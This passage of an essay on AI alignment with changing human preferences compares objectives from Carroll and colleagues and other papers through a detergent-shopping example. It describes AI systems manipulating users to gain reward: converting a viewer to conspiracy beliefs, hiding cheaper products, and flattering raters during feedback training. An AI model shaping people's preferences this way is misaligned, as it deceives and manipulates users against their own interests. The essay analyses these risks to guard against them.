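An assistant without influence couldn't gain this way. Whatever it asked, its expected estimate after the answer would equal its prediction, so it could become more certain but couldn't plan to get a more convenient answer. The essay *reward function learning the value function* treats this as a design goal for a household robot that doesn't yet know whether its task is cooking or washing. Ideally, the learning process would be "uninfluenceable", but many of the same benefits come from the weaker property of being "unriggable", which means that the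 robot can't shift the expected result of its learning.

Lleo and Runggaldier (2024), in *On the separation of estimation and control in risk-sensitive investment problems*, note that investment is unusual among control problems because the strategy doesn't affect the observations. This helps explain why an investor can estimate the hidden state first and invest second. A small investor can't shift the hidden state either.

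Large investors are a closer match for the assistant. Eksi and Ku (2017) study one whose trades affect prices. *Portfolio optimization for a large investor controlling market sentiment under partial information* (Altay, Colaneri and Eksi, 2017) models a market that switches between hidden states, such as bull and bear, at rates the investor's actions can change. In its numerical example, an investor with this influence always does better than one without it. In a bull market with plenty of time left, the influential investor even sells short, presumably because changing market sentiment is worth more than the trade itself. We can tell whether this strategy worked because the investor's utility function stays the same, whereas the assistant changes the preferences by which we would judge its actions.

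### Eight objectives for a changing person

Carroll and colleagues set out this problem in general form. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions:

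$$\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a), \qquad R_\theta(s, a, s')$$

An action $a$ can change both the world $s$ and the person $\theta$, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function. The equation with $bu$ is a simple case of a rule for how $\theta$ changes. A system influences the person if $\theta$ evolves differently than it would if the system did nothing.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob gives conspiracy videos $-100$ points until he watches one, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives them 100. A system that maximises his total satisfaction over three or more steps, judging each step by his preferences at the time, will always convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simplified setting with two possible sets of preferences. If an irreversible change allows higher average satisfaction than any plan without it, maximising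 satisfaction over a long enough period always leads to influence.

They compare eight possible objectives. The third column shows how each applies to Nadia's two plans, assuming that without the assistant she would have kept buying the green detergent.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Plan for Nadia | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Messages | Rewards making her easier to please |
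| Final reward | Hers at the end | Messages | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Green | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | Green | Can't help her improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, with influence forbidden | Green | May allow little beyond inaction |
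| Myopic reward | Hers now, for this step only | Green | Ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All she could come to have, none worse off than under inaction | Green | Often only inaction qualifies |

Most of the objectives give the right result in this case, but each fails in others. A myopic system will show clickbait, which pleases people briefly and then makes them distrust the site. Under the initial reward objective, the assistant encourages Derek to become a poet because his initial preferences favour it, and he ends up in a life he dislikes. Under ParetoUD, an assistant couldn't keep Bob away from conspiracy videos if he already believed in them, unless he would also stay away if it did nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are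 too cautious to be practical.

They find the same problem in current training methods. Training recommender systems to maximise long-term engagement resembles optimising real-time reward. The usual training of language models on human feedback is closer to optimising final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when flattery may already have influenced them.

Their examples are small, contain no data from real people, and assume that the designer knows $\theta$ and how it changes. That assumption strengthens the argument, as they point out, because the dilemma remains even with perfect knowledge. Defining influence is a bigger practical difficulty, because it's hard to say what "doing nothing" means for an assistant that Nadia has used every week for two years.

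### Limiting influence

*Constructive Alignment* replies that influence is normal and unavoidable, and that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction far too often. It proposes maximising a person's estimated well-being within limits on how the system may change that person.

One limit, bounded influence, caps the gap between the person's expected preferences and what they would be under a baseline policy, both at each moment and summed over time. In the linear model, the gap after $n$ weeks of the green page is $bn$, or 0.5 euros after 50 weeks. The cap at each moment limits only the size of the gap, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. The sum is also a strange measure, because it keeps growing for as long as a change lasts, and even one small, welcome change would eventually exceed any fixed cap.

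Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back, doesn't reject what happened. Alone, it would permit the messages about one household, since Nadia ends up with a weight of 0.5 and prefers that plan by 9 points to 7. Epistemic integrity, another limit, forbids making her factual beliefs less accurate, so it would rule out the messages if they were false. The remaining two limits protect her from conflict between short-term wants and deeper values, and keep her options open when the system's estimate of what she wants is uncertain.

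*Constructive Alignment* accepts that non-intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, and suggests a human tutor as a possible baseline for an AI tutor. Choosing the baseline to suit the case makes the framework more flexible than ParetoUD, but the designer has to decide in advance which kind of influence is normal.

### Which Nadia to serve

Even a perfect filter does not determine whether the assistant should act on Nadia's past, present or future weight, or on the one she would endorse after reflection.

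There is a strong reason to follow a past preference when the person meant it to bind them later. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Preferences from before the assistant arrived are also the only ones it can't have influenced. But if the assistant always gives past preferences priority, it will never respond when Nadia changes her mind.

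*static vs dynamic alignment* argues that an AI system should follow what a person wants now, though training is more likely to produce one that follows what the person wanted at the time of training. Today's Nadia has to live with the purchase, knows her circumstances and can complain if the assistant gets it wrong. Following her present preferences is also different from maximising her satisfaction over time. An assistant that only tries to send what she wants this week has no reason to write the messages, although it may still change her preferences by accident, as the green page did.

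However, what someone does today can be a poor guide to what they value. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) describes an employee who values honesty but follows a manager's instruction to withhold information from a client during negotiations. People often make such short-term compromises and later return to their values. An assistant that updated its estimates quickly would estimate that the employee no longer valued honesty.

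Serving predicted preferences makes sense for purchases that last, such as a washing machine. But the forecast must leave out the assistant's future influence. Otherwise the assistant could forecast that Nadia will care more next year because of the green page, and use that forecast to justify showing her the page. Setting future $u$ to zero in the forecast avoids this, and the natural shifts objective is based on the same idea.

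The preferences she would endorse after careful and informed reflection may, in principle, have the best claim to guide the assistant. They are also the hardest to estimate, because she may never reflect that way, and the filter then has no measurement of them. An assistant that acts on them against her stated wishes is relying on its own theory of what she ought to want.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a compromise from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes a weighted combination of the values of past, present and expected future selves. In the two-week example, equal weights for the two Nadias give each plan 6 points. If the later Nadia gets slightly more weight, the plan with the messages scores higher, even though she would exist only because of them.

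*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the whole approach of fitting AI systems to a utility function, and proposes that they follow standards appropriate to their social role. We expect a good pharmacist to respect customers' wishes without trying to change their tastes, and we could expect the same of an AI shopping assistant.

For detergent, Nadia's present preferences seem the best default, since a mistake costs a euro or two and she can correct it next week. The case for following explicit earlier commitments is stronger when the stakes are high and temptation is predictable.

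### Which changes are legitimate

None of these choices determines whether a change in Nadia's values was good. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical example can describe objectionable or welcome influence, depending on the story attached to it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't evaluate beforehand. If so, an assistant that only allowed changes Nadia would approve in advance might prevent some of the most valuable ones.

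*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses working criteria for conversations with language models. A change of position counts as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. Helping someone articulate values they already held is also acceptable. Judging a change by how it came about is more promising than judging it only by the final position. But skilled manipulation can also leave a person feeling that the new view is their own.

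Suppose one assistant raises Nadia's weight from 0.5 to 1.5 by showing her accurate figures on pollution, and another does it by hiding the cheaper products and praising every green purchase. If the rise is equally fast, both have the same $b$, the same estimates and the same $P$. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at what each assistant showed her and hid from her.
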